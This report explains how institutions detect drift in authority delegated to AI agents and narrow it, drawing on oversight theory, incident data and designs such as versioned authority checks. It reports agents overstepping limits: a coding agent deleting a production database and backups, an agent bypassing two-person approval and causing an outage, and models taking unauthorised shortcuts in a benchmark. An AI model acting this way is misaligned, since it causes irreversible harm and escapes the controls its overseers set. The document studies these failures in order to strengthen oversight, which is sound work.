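# Narrowing delegated authority after drift: how institutions take back powers given to automated systems

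## What is delegated authority, and how does it drift?

Delegated authority is permission to act on someone else's behalf. For example, a legislature lets an agency write detailed rules, and a shop lets a clerk refund customers up to a set amount. Institutions now give the same kind of permission to software. AI agents, which are systems that take several steps towards a goal with little human involvement, pay refunds and change code, and some cars drive with no one on board. Such permission rests on a purpose, some evidence that the system does the job well enough, and the conditions at the time it was granted. These can change while the permission stays the same, and the institution then has to decide how much of it to take back.

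The principal grants authority, and the delegate acts under that grant. (Economists and political scientists usually call the delegate an "agent", which can be confusing because the word now also means a kind of software.) The *authority ceiling* is the most that the principal has agreed the delegate may ever do. *Effective authority* is what the delegate may do today. It can be narrower than the ceiling but never broader, and engineers can specify it formally as a set of permitted actions. A *permitted transition* is a change of state that the rules allow. For instance, an automatic alert might be enough to move a payment system from "active" to "suspended", while moving it back requires a manager's signature.

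In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish capability (what a system can do) from authority (what it has a right to do). Among people, professional norms and personal accountability maintain this distinction. In software, Bucci and Lu argue, it exists only if someone has built in access controls and checks at the moment of action. Without those, a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

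Even a working check enforces only what a credential specifies, and a credential usually doesn't specify what the access is for. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that, during a routine task, used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed its holder to destroy live data. The agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

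### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent decides 100 refunds a day and may pay up to $375 on each without a person's approval. The retailer is the principal, the agent is the delegate, and $375 is both the ceiling and, for now, the effective limit. The agent's payment account may well be able to send $5,000, but that capability doesn't change what the retailer agreed to.

At launch the agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, about two a day. Some months later the rate is 6%, or six a day. If every error were a full $375 refund to someone owed nothing, the daily loss would rise from $750 to $2,250. The real loss would be smaller, because many refunds are modest and some of the errors are valid claims that the agent refused.

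The agent has not broken any rules. It has never paid more than $375, and nobody has changed the grant. But the retailer agreed to that grant based on evidence of two errors a day, and that evidence is now out of date. Drift is this growing gap between the authority in use and the purpose, evidence or conditions that justified it.

### Four sources of drift

**The system changes.** A supplier may replace the underlying model, or somebody may connect a new tool; *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026) lists new tool access among the ways an approved deployment can go beyond what was approved. An agent can also change through what it accumulates in use. Wang and colleagues describe how a Claude agent, built by the AI company Anthropic, ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers repeatedly talked it into discounts and free goods. The agent's formal powers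 were the same at the end as at the start, but it set prices to zero and bought a live fish, among other things, and the venture went broke.

**The surroundings change.** Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories on GitHub after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot was working as before, but the owners had withdrawn public access. Bucci and Lu conclude more generally that authority may be valid when it is granted but no longer valid when the system acts, so a check at the start of a session is too early. The refund agent's surroundings might change if a group of fraudsters discovered which story gets a claim paid.

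**Authority granted for one purpose gets used for others.** In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent had inherited the engineer's place in a governance process as well as a set of permissions. Authority can also drift through routine use, as when a retailer's staff start sending warranty claims to the refund agent because it is quick.

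**Supervisors check less closely over time.** A Tesla driver had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, it was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car went under a tractor-trailer. During those 37 minutes, the car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds. At the retailer, the manager who used to read twenty of the agent's decisions every Friday reads five, then none. Reading fewer decisions lengthens the time before anyone notices a rise in the agent's error rate, but does not itself cause the rise.

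Real cases mix these sources, and deciding which one applies takes judgement. Wang and colleagues classify the Copilot case as overextended authority rather than changed surroundings. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. For example, restoring last month's model undoes a bad update but does nothing about fraudsters.

### Bureaucratic drift

People worried about delegates departing from their mandate long before software existed. Political scientists call the gap between a legislature's intent and an agency's conduct *bureaucratic drift*, and trace the theory to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (1987). Elected officials delegate much policymaking to unelected bureaucrats but have limited means of watching them, so the bureaucrats may not carry out what the officials wanted. McCubbins and colleagues divide the available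 controls into oversight, which means monitoring, rewarding and punishing, and administrative procedures, which shape how an agency reaches a decision.

*Abdication or Delegation?*, a later essay by McCubbins on the US Congress, names three conditions under which the delegate's choices leave the principal worse off: the delegate can act without asking first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to overturn the result. The refund agent meets the first condition by design and partly meets the third, since money that has left the account is hard to get back.

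McCubbins also explains why a principal that sees the drift may fail to correct it. The House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to override an agency, so an agency that pleases any one of them can keep its policy. Similarly, if a company's sales and finance departments must both agree to lower the $375 limit, and sales likes fast refunds, sales can block the change even when finance has good figures to support it.

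His essay also distinguishes two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, and in "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for affected groups to complain. McCubbins thinks fire alarm oversight suits politicians better and reports that it is more common. It would work badly for the retailer, because customers will complain when the agent refuses their valid claims, but few will report receiving $200 too much.

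The theory only partly fits automated delegates. It relies on conflicting interests, but the refund agent can go from 2% to 6% by making more mistakes, with no interest of its own. Much of Congress's control over agencies also comes from officials anticipating harm to their budgets and careers. An ordinary refund agent has no budget or career to protect, so there is less reason to expect the threat of a cut to improve its conduct. The theory's point about procedure still applies, which is that a principal that cannot watch every decision has to build its control into how decisions are made.

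### Normalization of deviance

In bureaucratic drift, the problem lies with the delegate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different problem, in which the people responsible for judging a risk gradually accept more of it. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

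Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the loss of Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later, where the problem was falling insulation foam. In both histories the warning signs were hard to read when they appeared. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Some incidents were so odd that they seemed unlikely to happen again, while others became so frequent that they seemed to show the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

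NASA held a formal four-tier review before every launch. The review was adversarial and open to all, but it ratified the drift instead of stopping it. Senior reviewers depended on the project groups for information, and each finding that the anomaly was safe to fly became the basis for the next assessment. Vaughan stresses that people followed the rules, and that following them added to their confidence.

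The same thing could happen at the retailer without anybody being careless. If each monthly report compares the error rate only with the previous month's, a rise from 2% to 3% looks small, and so does a rise from 3% to 4%. The rate could triple to 6% without anyone having approved an increase of that size. Comparing each month's rate with the rate at launch would show the full increase.

A weakness of Vaughan's evidence is that both her cases are disasters. Plenty of organisations must have accepted an anomaly and been right, but those decisions don't lead to boards of inquiry. NASA also halted flights for problems that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, while it kept flying with ambiguous ones. Her evidence therefore suggests that standards slip where the signals are unclear and stopping is expensive, not that they always slip. Both conditions apply to a refund agent whose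 performance has declined slightly.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, extends the argument to AI systems that only advise. An official keeps the right to sign, but the software that selects the documents and drafts the recommendation comes to determine most of what the official approves. This is in tension with Bucci and Lu's view that a system that only recommends exercises no authority. Their view is formally correct, but the distinction matters little once the supervisor approves every draft. Niu's statistical evidence is weaker than the argument. Across countries between 2016 and 2024, stronger and more digitised administrations tended to have fewer publicly visible AI failures, but a count of visible failures cannot show whether other failures were hidden or never happened.

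### What the incident counts can tell

Wang and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to count these problems among AI agents. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of news-reported cases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as both stood on June 17, 2026. They searched the records by product name, tag and title and found 979 candidates, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the source reports, they excluded 255 cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people dealing with it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure.

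Accumulated behavioural drift covers 56 of the 695 incidents (8%). In these, an agent's behaviour moved away from its intended role, or from what the user now wanted, over repeated interaction. Overextension of delegated authority, where permission for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities, covers 44 (6%). One incident can fall into several categories, so the two may together include fewer than 100 separate incidents.

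The headings also don't match drift in authority very closely. The 56 include ChatGPT addressing users by first names that it had inferred from earlier conversations, which is unwelcome but hardly a misuse of delegated power. A person was involved at each step in 43 of the 56 cases. By contrast, 28 of the 44 overextension cases were at high autonomy, where the agent acts on its own between check-ins. The Tesla crash is under a third heading, unhealthy dependency, where most of the 54 cases concern emotional attachment to chatbots.

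The coding looks sound. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, ran from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 kinds). Coverage is less complete. When the team checked 280 of the records that their searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the set, which would mean some 230 missing cases if the rest are similar. The larger gap is in what newspapers report, since they cover a deleted database but not an error rate that creeps from 2% to 6%. Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe reported incidents and do not measure how often agents fail in use. The counts show that both kinds of failure happen in many sorts of product, but a retailer cannot use them to estimate the odds that its own agent will drift.

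### Three responses

If the retailer believes the 6% figure (whether it should is a question of measurement), it can narrow the grant, escalate more decisions or review the rules. In practice, people conflate these three responses.

Narrowing removes permitted actions or adds conditions to them, and permits nothing new. If the retailer lowers the limit from $375 to $100, the agent may no longer pay a $250 claim on its own, however clear the case. The ceiling can stay at $375. Narrowing is milder than switching the agent off, but judging by the incident record, many products do not offer it. Where Wang and colleagues found a limiting control, it usually covered the whole capability. For example, the software company Figma disabled one of its design tools after the tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

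Escalation passes a particular decision to someone with more authority, whereas narrowing reduces what the delegate may do. With escalation, the agent's limit can stay at $375 while it hands over the claims it cannot settle, such as those with no receipt. The two responses overlap, since a $250 claim that the agent may no longer pay has to go to somebody else. Escalation also takes staff time, and a tired reviewer who approves everything brings back the loosened supervision described above.

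In a formal review, someone entitled to decide considers whether the rules themselves are right, including the $375 limit and the 2% standard behind it, and records a decision to keep, change or end the grant. The decision need not make the rules stricter. If the typical error is a $10 overpayment, six a day cost $60, and the retailer may reasonably prefer that to paying another clerk. But reviews are slow, and over a 30-day review with no other measure in place, the agent would get about 180 decisions wrong, compared with 60 at the old rate.

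## What evidence shows that authority should be taken back?

The retailer's case for narrowing the refund agent's authority rests on a 6% error rate, which someone has to measure. An institution can check whether an agent stayed within its authority or whether its decisions were good. These checks can give different results, because an agent can get worse at its job without exceeding its authority, or do the job well while exceeding it.

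### Comparing actions with grants

A delegate has drifted if it starts using a new kind of tool or resource, or taking a new kind of action, and no new approval accounts for the change. For example, the refund agent, which may read orders and pay refunds, would have drifted if it started reading staff payroll records without new approval, however well it read them. To detect this, the retailer needs a record of the permissions it granted, a record of the agent's actions and a way to match them.

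It is hard to match actions to the grants that authorized them because ordinary logs record who did what but not under which grant, as Mishra and Sharad explain in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026). In their example, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short time. If the user had given it several tasks, those five log entries could belong to a single task, to one task per tool or to five separate tasks. Mishra and Sharad prove that such a log cannot show which, because different assignments of actions to grants would leave the same entries. Their remedy is a gateway, software between the agent and its tools that labels each action with its grant as the action happens. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the gateway links the sub-agent's grant to the original one.

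The link between permission and action also has to be hard to forge. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a system that signed permissions and requests as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the fix was a single signature covering both.

Once every action has a label, Mishra and Sharad can define an *envelope* for each grant, which is the set of all combinations of tool, action, resource type and sensitivity that the agent and its sub-agents have used. Drift occurs when the envelope grows without an approval that covers the growth. For example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, which the task could plausibly require. It then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a chat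 channel with many members.

The detector uses the combinations from the early part of the work as a baseline. It then looks for later combinations that are both new and high-impact, such as sharing something outside the company or writing to a sensitive resource. It flags any such combination if no approval was recorded after the change.

Mishra and Sharad only sketch this detector, and their experiments test the labelling. In a simulated workload where agents read from several tools in parallel, grouping log entries by which call triggered which recovered a median of 6% of a grant's actions. The gateway recovers every action that passes through it. In a small deployment, it added 247 bytes per action and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The comparison looks feasible with little overhead, but the experiments do not show how often the detector would miss drift or raise a false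 alarm.

### What the comparison misses

The detector's baseline is a weak point. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that an agent could finish within its permissions but that also offered a useful shortcut outside them. In one task, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but searches a manager's mailbox for more material. None of the tasks involved an attacker. The most capable of the 13 models took at least one unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without any. These rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task contained such a shortcut. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the task, which a detector that learns its baseline from early events would treat as normal.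 The retailer can avoid this by writing the baseline from the grant, though that takes more work.

A low rate of overstepping can also be misleading, because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks.

The comparison also cannot detect worse decisions when the scope stays the same. When the refund agent's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the wrong refunds use the same tool, action and kind of account as the right ones, so the envelope does not change. The comparison also does not show who is affected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a shared calendar, where access does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting, and recommends that permissions name people as well as resources.

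Bucci describes another gap, "ghost execution", in which a credential keeps working after its purpose has ended. Suppose the retailer lets the agent refund a recalled kettle without a receipt, and the recall then ends. If nobody updates the grant, later kettle refunds without a receipt will still comply with it.

Even a recorded approval is not conclusive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners oversee AI assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. In Mishra and Sharad's sketch, approving an action afterwards clears its flag, so a manager who approves everything would in effect disable the detector. Actions that bypass the gateway leave no entry to compare.

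Some changes are easier to catch before the agent runs. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes a structured list of an agent's declared tools, permissions and approval steps. Software can compare versions of this list to find changes. In a test on deliberately altered lists, the comparison found every change, but the test covered only the kinds of change that the list records. The comparison would detect the removal of the refund agent's approval step, but not an agent using unchanged permissions badly.

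### Masking

Someone has to check the agent's decisions to find out whether they are getting worse, but checking can also hide the decline. If a clerk reviews the agent's refunds and fixes errors before the retailer pays, the retailer's results can stay good while the agent's decisions get worse. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*.

He separates two measures. The *raw success rate* is the share of the delegate's decisions that are right before anyone corrects them, and the *corrected success rate* is the share that are right afterwards. If the reviewer catches a fixed fraction of the errors (the catch rate), then:

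corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × catch rate

In Azevedo's example, the delegate's raw rate of correct decisions is 0.667, and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. The reviewer therefore fixes 0.233 of all decisions, which raises the rate to 0.90. His *masking index*, the corrected rate divided by the raw rate, is 1.35. A principal who judged the delegate by the corrected results would overstate its competence by 35%.

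The size of that overstatement depends on how the principal estimates the raw rate. Azevedo derives 0.667 from a model in which the delegate's true skill is 0.80, but the estimate shrinks towards zero as old records lose weight. Using 0.80 in the formula instead gives a corrected rate of 0.94 and an overstatement of 17.5%.

For the refund agent, the formula gives these figures if a clerk checks all 100 daily decisions and catches 70% of the errors:

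| | At launch | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors per day | 2 | 6 |
| Errors left after the clerk's check | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Raw success rate | 98% | 94% |
| Corrected success rate | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Masking index | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The errors left after the clerk's check triple, from 0.6 to 1.8 a day, but the index barely moves because the agent is still usually right. A manager who sees 98.2% might be content, since the agent alone did slightly worse at launch. For a delegate like this, the retailer would learn more from counting errors. The remaining errors would stay level only if the clerk caught a larger share as the agent got worse. For instance, a clerk who caught 90% of the agent's six daily errors would leave 0.6, the same as at launch. Azevedo's model doesn't cover this case because it holds the catch rate fixed.

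To measure the raw rate, the retailer has to save each of the agent's decisions before the clerk changes it, and have someone check a sample of the originals. That person will make mistakes as well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction. If a checker passes a share *s* of right decisions and a share *a* of wrong ones, then:

observed rate = *s* × true rate + *a* × (1 − true rate)

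Suppose the checker passes 99% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones. If the true error rate tripled from 2% at launch to 6% later, the retailer would see it roughly double, from 2.4% to 5.1%. The retailer can calculate the true rate if it knows both of the checker's pass rates.

A review can also change right decisions to wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) reports a pairing of language models in which a second step corrected 263 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong. When the models swapped roles, the second step reduced accuracy overall. Azevedo's formula has no term for errors that reviewers introduce, so it overstates the corrected rate wherever they occur.

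The evidence for the wider theory is thin. Azevedo is an independent researcher working alone, and he tested the model mainly on simulations built from its own assumptions. In those simulations, a policy that relied only on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. He also reconstructed a software-delivery workflow with 2,400 items, in which the review stage had a raw rate of 0.62 and a corrected rate of 0.90. By arithmetic, masking occurs wherever reviewers fix errors without adding new ones, but neither test shows how large the effect is in working institutions.

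### Police patrols and fire alarms

Checking a sample of decisions is "police patrol" oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts this with waiting for "fire alarm" complaints. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, list what each involves. Patrols mean reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, all of which take the principal's time and money. Alarms need some preparation too, because affected people must have access to information, standing to challenge a decision in court and help acting together. At the retailer, this could mean telling customers why the agent refused a claim and giving them a person to appeal to.

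McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms because interest groups do the watching, while legislators take the credit for fixing what their constituents care about. Their argument doesn't show that alarms find most drift. Congress also seems to do more than wait for complaints. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that it oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

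Few customers report an overpayment. If the agent's four extra daily errors were all overpayments, the error rate would triple while the number of complaints stayed flat. Customers also can't complain about an agent reading payroll records, because they never see it happen.

A patrol can find overpayments, but it finds them late and partly by luck. If the manager reads 20 randomly chosen decisions every Friday, the chance of seeing no errors that day is 29% when the true error rate is 6% and 67% when it is 2%. One clean Friday is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low, and at the 6% rate the agent gets about 42 more decisions wrong before the next check. An error that affects one decision in a thousand would turn up in the sample about once a year. Still, sampling makes a patrol practical. Cuellar (2006) proposes systematic audits of sampled decisions as a way to monitor executive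 discretion without closely reviewing every case.

A retailer has reason to be cautious about replacing both methods with a language model that reads all 100 decisions a day. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports an experiment on real conversations in which users had objected to an AI model's answer. Other models revised the answers with and without seeing the objection. The larger of these models resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. A separate, stronger model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision based on the objection had solved the problem, that model chose it 34% of the time if the larger model had written the revisions, and 54% if a smaller one had.

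Those figures are unreliable because a model also decided whether each problem was solved, and on the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was good on deliberately corrupted answers. On those, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 81% for the smaller one's. An automated patrol can evidently miss errors that users notice, so the retailer should keep its complaints line.

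Who hears the complaints also matters. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, presents a choice between internal overseers who are biased against consumers and external monitoring that makes officials worry too much about being investigated. The retailer faces a similar choice if the team that runs the refund agent also judges complaints about it.

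### Immediate restriction or inquiry

An immediate restriction is easiest to justify when the evidence of an unauthorised action needs little interpretation and waiting could cause irreversible harm. In the sales example, sharing pay data with a broad channel meets both conditions, but searching the customer database does not. Mishra and Sharad note that an envelope can grow through harmless improvisation, a badly written grant or manipulation, and they intend the flag to prompt a review.

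Missing evidence can also justify a restriction. Bucci argues that a system that cannot confirm its authority for an action should refuse by default, with explicit exceptions where refusal would do more harm, such as emergency access. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) applies a similar rule to an imagined software project in which a coding agent reuses an overly broad credential. The proposed system holds the change until a person decides, and does the same if it cannot determine how much access the credential gives.

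At the retailer, the responses might be:

| Evidence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $900 with no approval on record | Restrict payments now | The payment exceeds the ceiling, and the money is hard to recover |
| The agent reads payroll records | Block payroll access now | Refunds don't need it, so blocking costs little |
| A large random sample of uncorrected decisions shows 6% errors | Narrow the grant while a review begins | The sample measures the agent's own work, and losses continue each day |
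| Two errors appear in one Friday's sample of 20 | Read more decisions | At the old 2% rate, two or more would still appear about three times a year |
| Complaints double in a week | Inquire | A busy season or a new returns policy could explain it |
| The corrected rate falls but the raw rate doesn't | Inquire into the clerk's checking | The review has weakened, and the agent has not changed |

The agent's own account of its decision can justify an inquiry, but not taking back authority. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe scholars who equate delegation with abdication because they assume that expert bureaucrats will mislead legislators. An AI agent can mislead without intending to. If it has misread the refund policy, it will probably use the same misreading to judge its own decision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked a model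 to choose between another model's corrections. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the original error unaided, but in only 72% of cases where it had needed the user's feedback.

Mishra and Sharad's gateway treats labels that the agent supplies as untrusted hints and relies on its own records. An agent's report that it paid the wrong customer is still worth following up, because someone can check it against the payment record, but a report that it paid correctly adds little until someone has made that check.

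## What can be narrowed, and what makes the new limit hold?

Once the retailer accepts that the refund agent's error rate has risen to 6%, it has to choose what to take away. It could lower the $375 limit, but cutting another part of the grant may remove more errors with less disruption. The retailer also has to make the cut take effect, because refunds the agent approved this morning may still be waiting for payment, its access to the payment account still works, and it may have handed some of its work to another agent.

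### The parts of a grant

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats authority as a set of separate limits, so that an institution can tighten one and leave the rest alone. For the refund agent, the main ones might look like this:

| Part of the grant | Now | A possible cut |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Decide any refund claim | Stop deciding claims that a parcel never arrived |
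| Resources | All order records and the main payment account | Recent orders only, and an account holding one day's refunds |
| Amounts | $375 per refund | $100 per refund and $3,000 a day in total |
| Duration | No end date | Ends after 30 days unless a manager renews it |
| Autonomy | Decides and pays alone | Recommends a decision, and a clerk pays |
| Onward delegation | May pass work to other agents | May not pass on the power to pay |
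| Environment | Live payments | A test copy of the payment system |
| Required approvals | None up to $375 | A manager approves any second refund to the same customer |

Separate limits let the retailer restrict only the claims that are going wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 100 daily claims are for parcels that never arrived, and that fraudsters making such claims cause four of the six daily errors. Sending those claims to staff removes four errors and gives staff ten more claims to review. Lowering the limit to $100 might send them 40 claims, and the fraudsters could start claiming $95. But if a new model is making mistakes on every type of claim, sending one type to staff achieves little, while a lower limit at least caps the loss on each mistake.

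A tight limit can fail when a related limit is loose. With a limit of $100 per refund and no daily total, the agent could pay a $250 claim in three instalments. Shajari's trading example therefore limits the value of each order, the number of orders in a period, and the daily loss. It also forbids any consequential action that the grant does not mention, so an agent that gains a new tool still needs permission to use it.

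In the same example, the agent's autonomy has five levels. At the lowest, it may only observe. Each higher level adds a power: proposing orders, placing them after a person approves, placing them alone within its limits, and delegating to other agents. The level is independent of the order limit, so a bank could leave an agent's limit at $10,000 and still require a person to approve every order.

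### When a change counts as a narrowing

Shajari uses a containment relation to test whether a change permits anything new. For two sets of limits A and B,

A ⪯ B

means that A is no more permissive than B in any part of the grant. It follows that B allows every request that A allows:

{requests that A allows} ⊆ {requests that B allows}

Effective authority must always stay within the ceiling (effective authority ⪯ ceiling). A change is a narrowing if the new limits allow nothing that the old limits prohibited (new limits ⪯ old limits) and the two differ. Lowering the refund limit from $375 to $100 and changing nothing else is a narrowing, because every refund the agent may still pay was already allowed.

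Now suppose the retailer lowers the limit to $100 and, to make up for the slower service, also stops asking for receipts:

| Claim | Old grant | New grant |
|---|---|---|
| $250 with a receipt | Allowed | Not allowed |
| $90 with a receipt | Allowed | Allowed |
| $90 without a receipt | Not allowed | Allowed |

Each grant allows a claim that the other refuses, so neither contains the other, and Shajari calls them incomparable. The change is not a narrowing, because someone with no receipt can now get $90 from the agent, but it might still be sensible and might even reduce total losses.

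The distinction matters because institutions usually want narrowing to be quick and widening to be slow. According to Shajari, an earlier design, Zhang and Zhang's *Earned Authority*, lets authority shrink freely below a fixed ceiling but requires evidence for any increase or mixed change. Shajari's own design, ACCA, can apply a similar rule, which requires evidence whenever the new limits would allow even one request that the old ones blocked. Under such a rule, a manager on call could lower the refund limit at midnight but could not drop the receipt requirement in the same step. If the retailer wants both changes, it can lower the limit immediately and hold the receipt change until it has evidence.

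### From evidence to authority

ACCA recalculates an agent's effective authority when the reasons for it change. Suppose the retailer tested the refund agent before launch, found that it decided 98% of claims correctly, and relied on that test when it granted the $375 limit. The supplier then replaces the underlying model. ACCA would handle the change in five steps:

1. It registers the new model and looks up which evidence depended on the old one.
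2. It finds the launch test, which is still *valid*, because it is genuine and has not expired. But the test is no longer *applicable*, because it examined a different model. Evidence has to be both valid and applicable to count.
3. Without the launch test, nothing supports the claim that the agent decides refunds accurately.
4. The retailer's policy specifies what the agent may do when that claim lacks support, for example pay refunds of up to $100.
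5. The effective limit falls to $100, the ceiling stays at $375, and the version number of the agent's authority goes up by one.

In general form, the calculation has five inputs:

effective authority = F(ceiling, current conditions, usable evidence, supported claims, policy)

To narrow the agent's authority, the retailer only has to notice that it no longer has grounds for the old limit, not show that the new model is worse. This makes ACCA quick to respond, but the agent can also lose its authority after a harmless update until someone tests it again.

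An agent's authority may need to be narrowed even when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari describes a trading agent whose evidence comes from markets below a certain level of volatility. When volatility rises above that level, the evidence stops applying, even though the model, its tools and its credentials are the same. The policy can also restrict the agent without relying on evidence, for instance by forbidding new orders when an exchange halts trading.

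ACCA relies on people to record what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody noted that the launch test used honest customers, the arrival of fraudsters will not affect the agent's authority. ACCA also does not measure error rates, so the 6% finding has no effect until someone supplies it. Shajari acknowledges that even genuine, current and applicable evidence can mislead if an agent behaves differently in tests than at work.

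### Work approved under the old limit

A new limit applies to new requests, but some requests already have approval. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 of its authority and waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and version 42 comes into force without anyone editing the policy. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still send the order, even if it is now over the limit.

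ACCA attaches the version number to each approval. The program that carries out the order rejects it if that number differs from the current one. Here the approval has version 41 and the current version is 42, so the program rejects the order. The agent may then apply again if the policy permits, and a small enough order could get approval under version 42.

OWASP, which publishes security guidance, has described the same problem in purchasing. A purchasing agent gets authorization for a workflow, the user's spending limit then falls, and the workflow continues under the earlier authorization. OWASP recommends authorizing each action separately and letting permissions expire.

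Suppose the retailer's agent approves 30 refunds in the morning for payment at 6 p.m., and the limit drops to $100 at 2 p.m. Twelve of the refunds are now too large, but all 30 carry the old version number, so the payment program rejects them all at 6 p.m. and the other 18 need fresh approval. Shajari's prototype has one version number for the whole grant, so it cannot exempt work that a change doesn't affect. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly causing false alarms, each of which would cancel the pending work.

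The version number also rises when authority is restored. If the retailer restored the $375 limit the next day as version 43, the approvals from version 41 would still be out of date.

An approval can also go out of date while the limits stay the same. Shajari gives the example of an $8,000 order, within a $10,000 limit, that also needs clearance from compliance staff. If they withdraw the clearance while the order is in the queue, the agent's general authority stays the same, so its version number does too. ACCA's design includes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not.

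The timing of the check determines how much protection it gives. A check at approval does not stop the refunds waiting for 6 p.m. A check just before the payment program contacts the bank catches them, but the limit could still change in the brief gap between the check and the payment. To close that gap, the retailer would have to make the check and the payment a single operation, or persuade the bank to refuse old version numbers. Once the bank has irrevocably accepted a payment, a lower limit cannot stop it, and the retailer can only try to recover the money.

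### The trading tests

Shajari tested a prototype of ACCA on an open-source trading project called AI Hedge Fund, with a simulated broker. The main scenarios were:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requested an options trade and a kind of trade missing from its grant | The software refused both but let an ordinary order for Nvidia shares through |
| A different model replaced the one that the evidence covered | The agent's authority contracted |
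| The market entered conditions that the evidence did not cover | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, live trading ended, and the agent could only propose orders |
| The market returned to normal | The agent regained its earlier authority, under a new version number |
| The evidence stopped applying, but under a more tolerant policy | The agent kept live trading, with a limit of $5,000 |
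| A dashboard's colour theme changed | Authority and version number stayed the same |
| An order approved under version 1 arrived after version 2 took effect | The software rejected the order before it reached the broker |

In the market scenario, the ceiling was $30,000 throughout. From the same evidence, the cautious policy led to a limit of $1,000 and the tolerant policy to a limit of $5,000, so the evidence alone does not determine how far to cut. The retailer would still have to choose its own figure of $100.

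The prototype passed all its tests, which shows that the software follows the design. The tests are weak evidence that the design would work in an institution, because Shajari, an independent researcher with related patent applications pending, created the design, the software and the tests. The tests cover only trading. Shajari fed each change directly into the system, so the results do not show how long a real institution would take to notice one. The out-of-date order went to the check without waiting in a queue, and no real broker took part.

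The tests also lack a comparison with simpler methods. For example, the retailer could make every approval expire after ten minutes. That would stop the morning's refunds from going out at 6 p.m. and wouldn't require version numbers, although refunds approved less than ten minutes earlier could still go out. The retailer would also have to pay each refund within ten minutes or approve it again. Shajari proposes a comparison with short-lived approvals and other well-built alternatives but has not carried one out.

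### Live credentials and sub-agents

A version check can stop only actions that pass through it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database held a token that worked directly on live data. Similarly, if the refund agent holds a password for the payment account, lowering the limit in the retailer's records changes nothing at the bank. The retailer has to replace the password, or give it only to a payment program that checks each refund.

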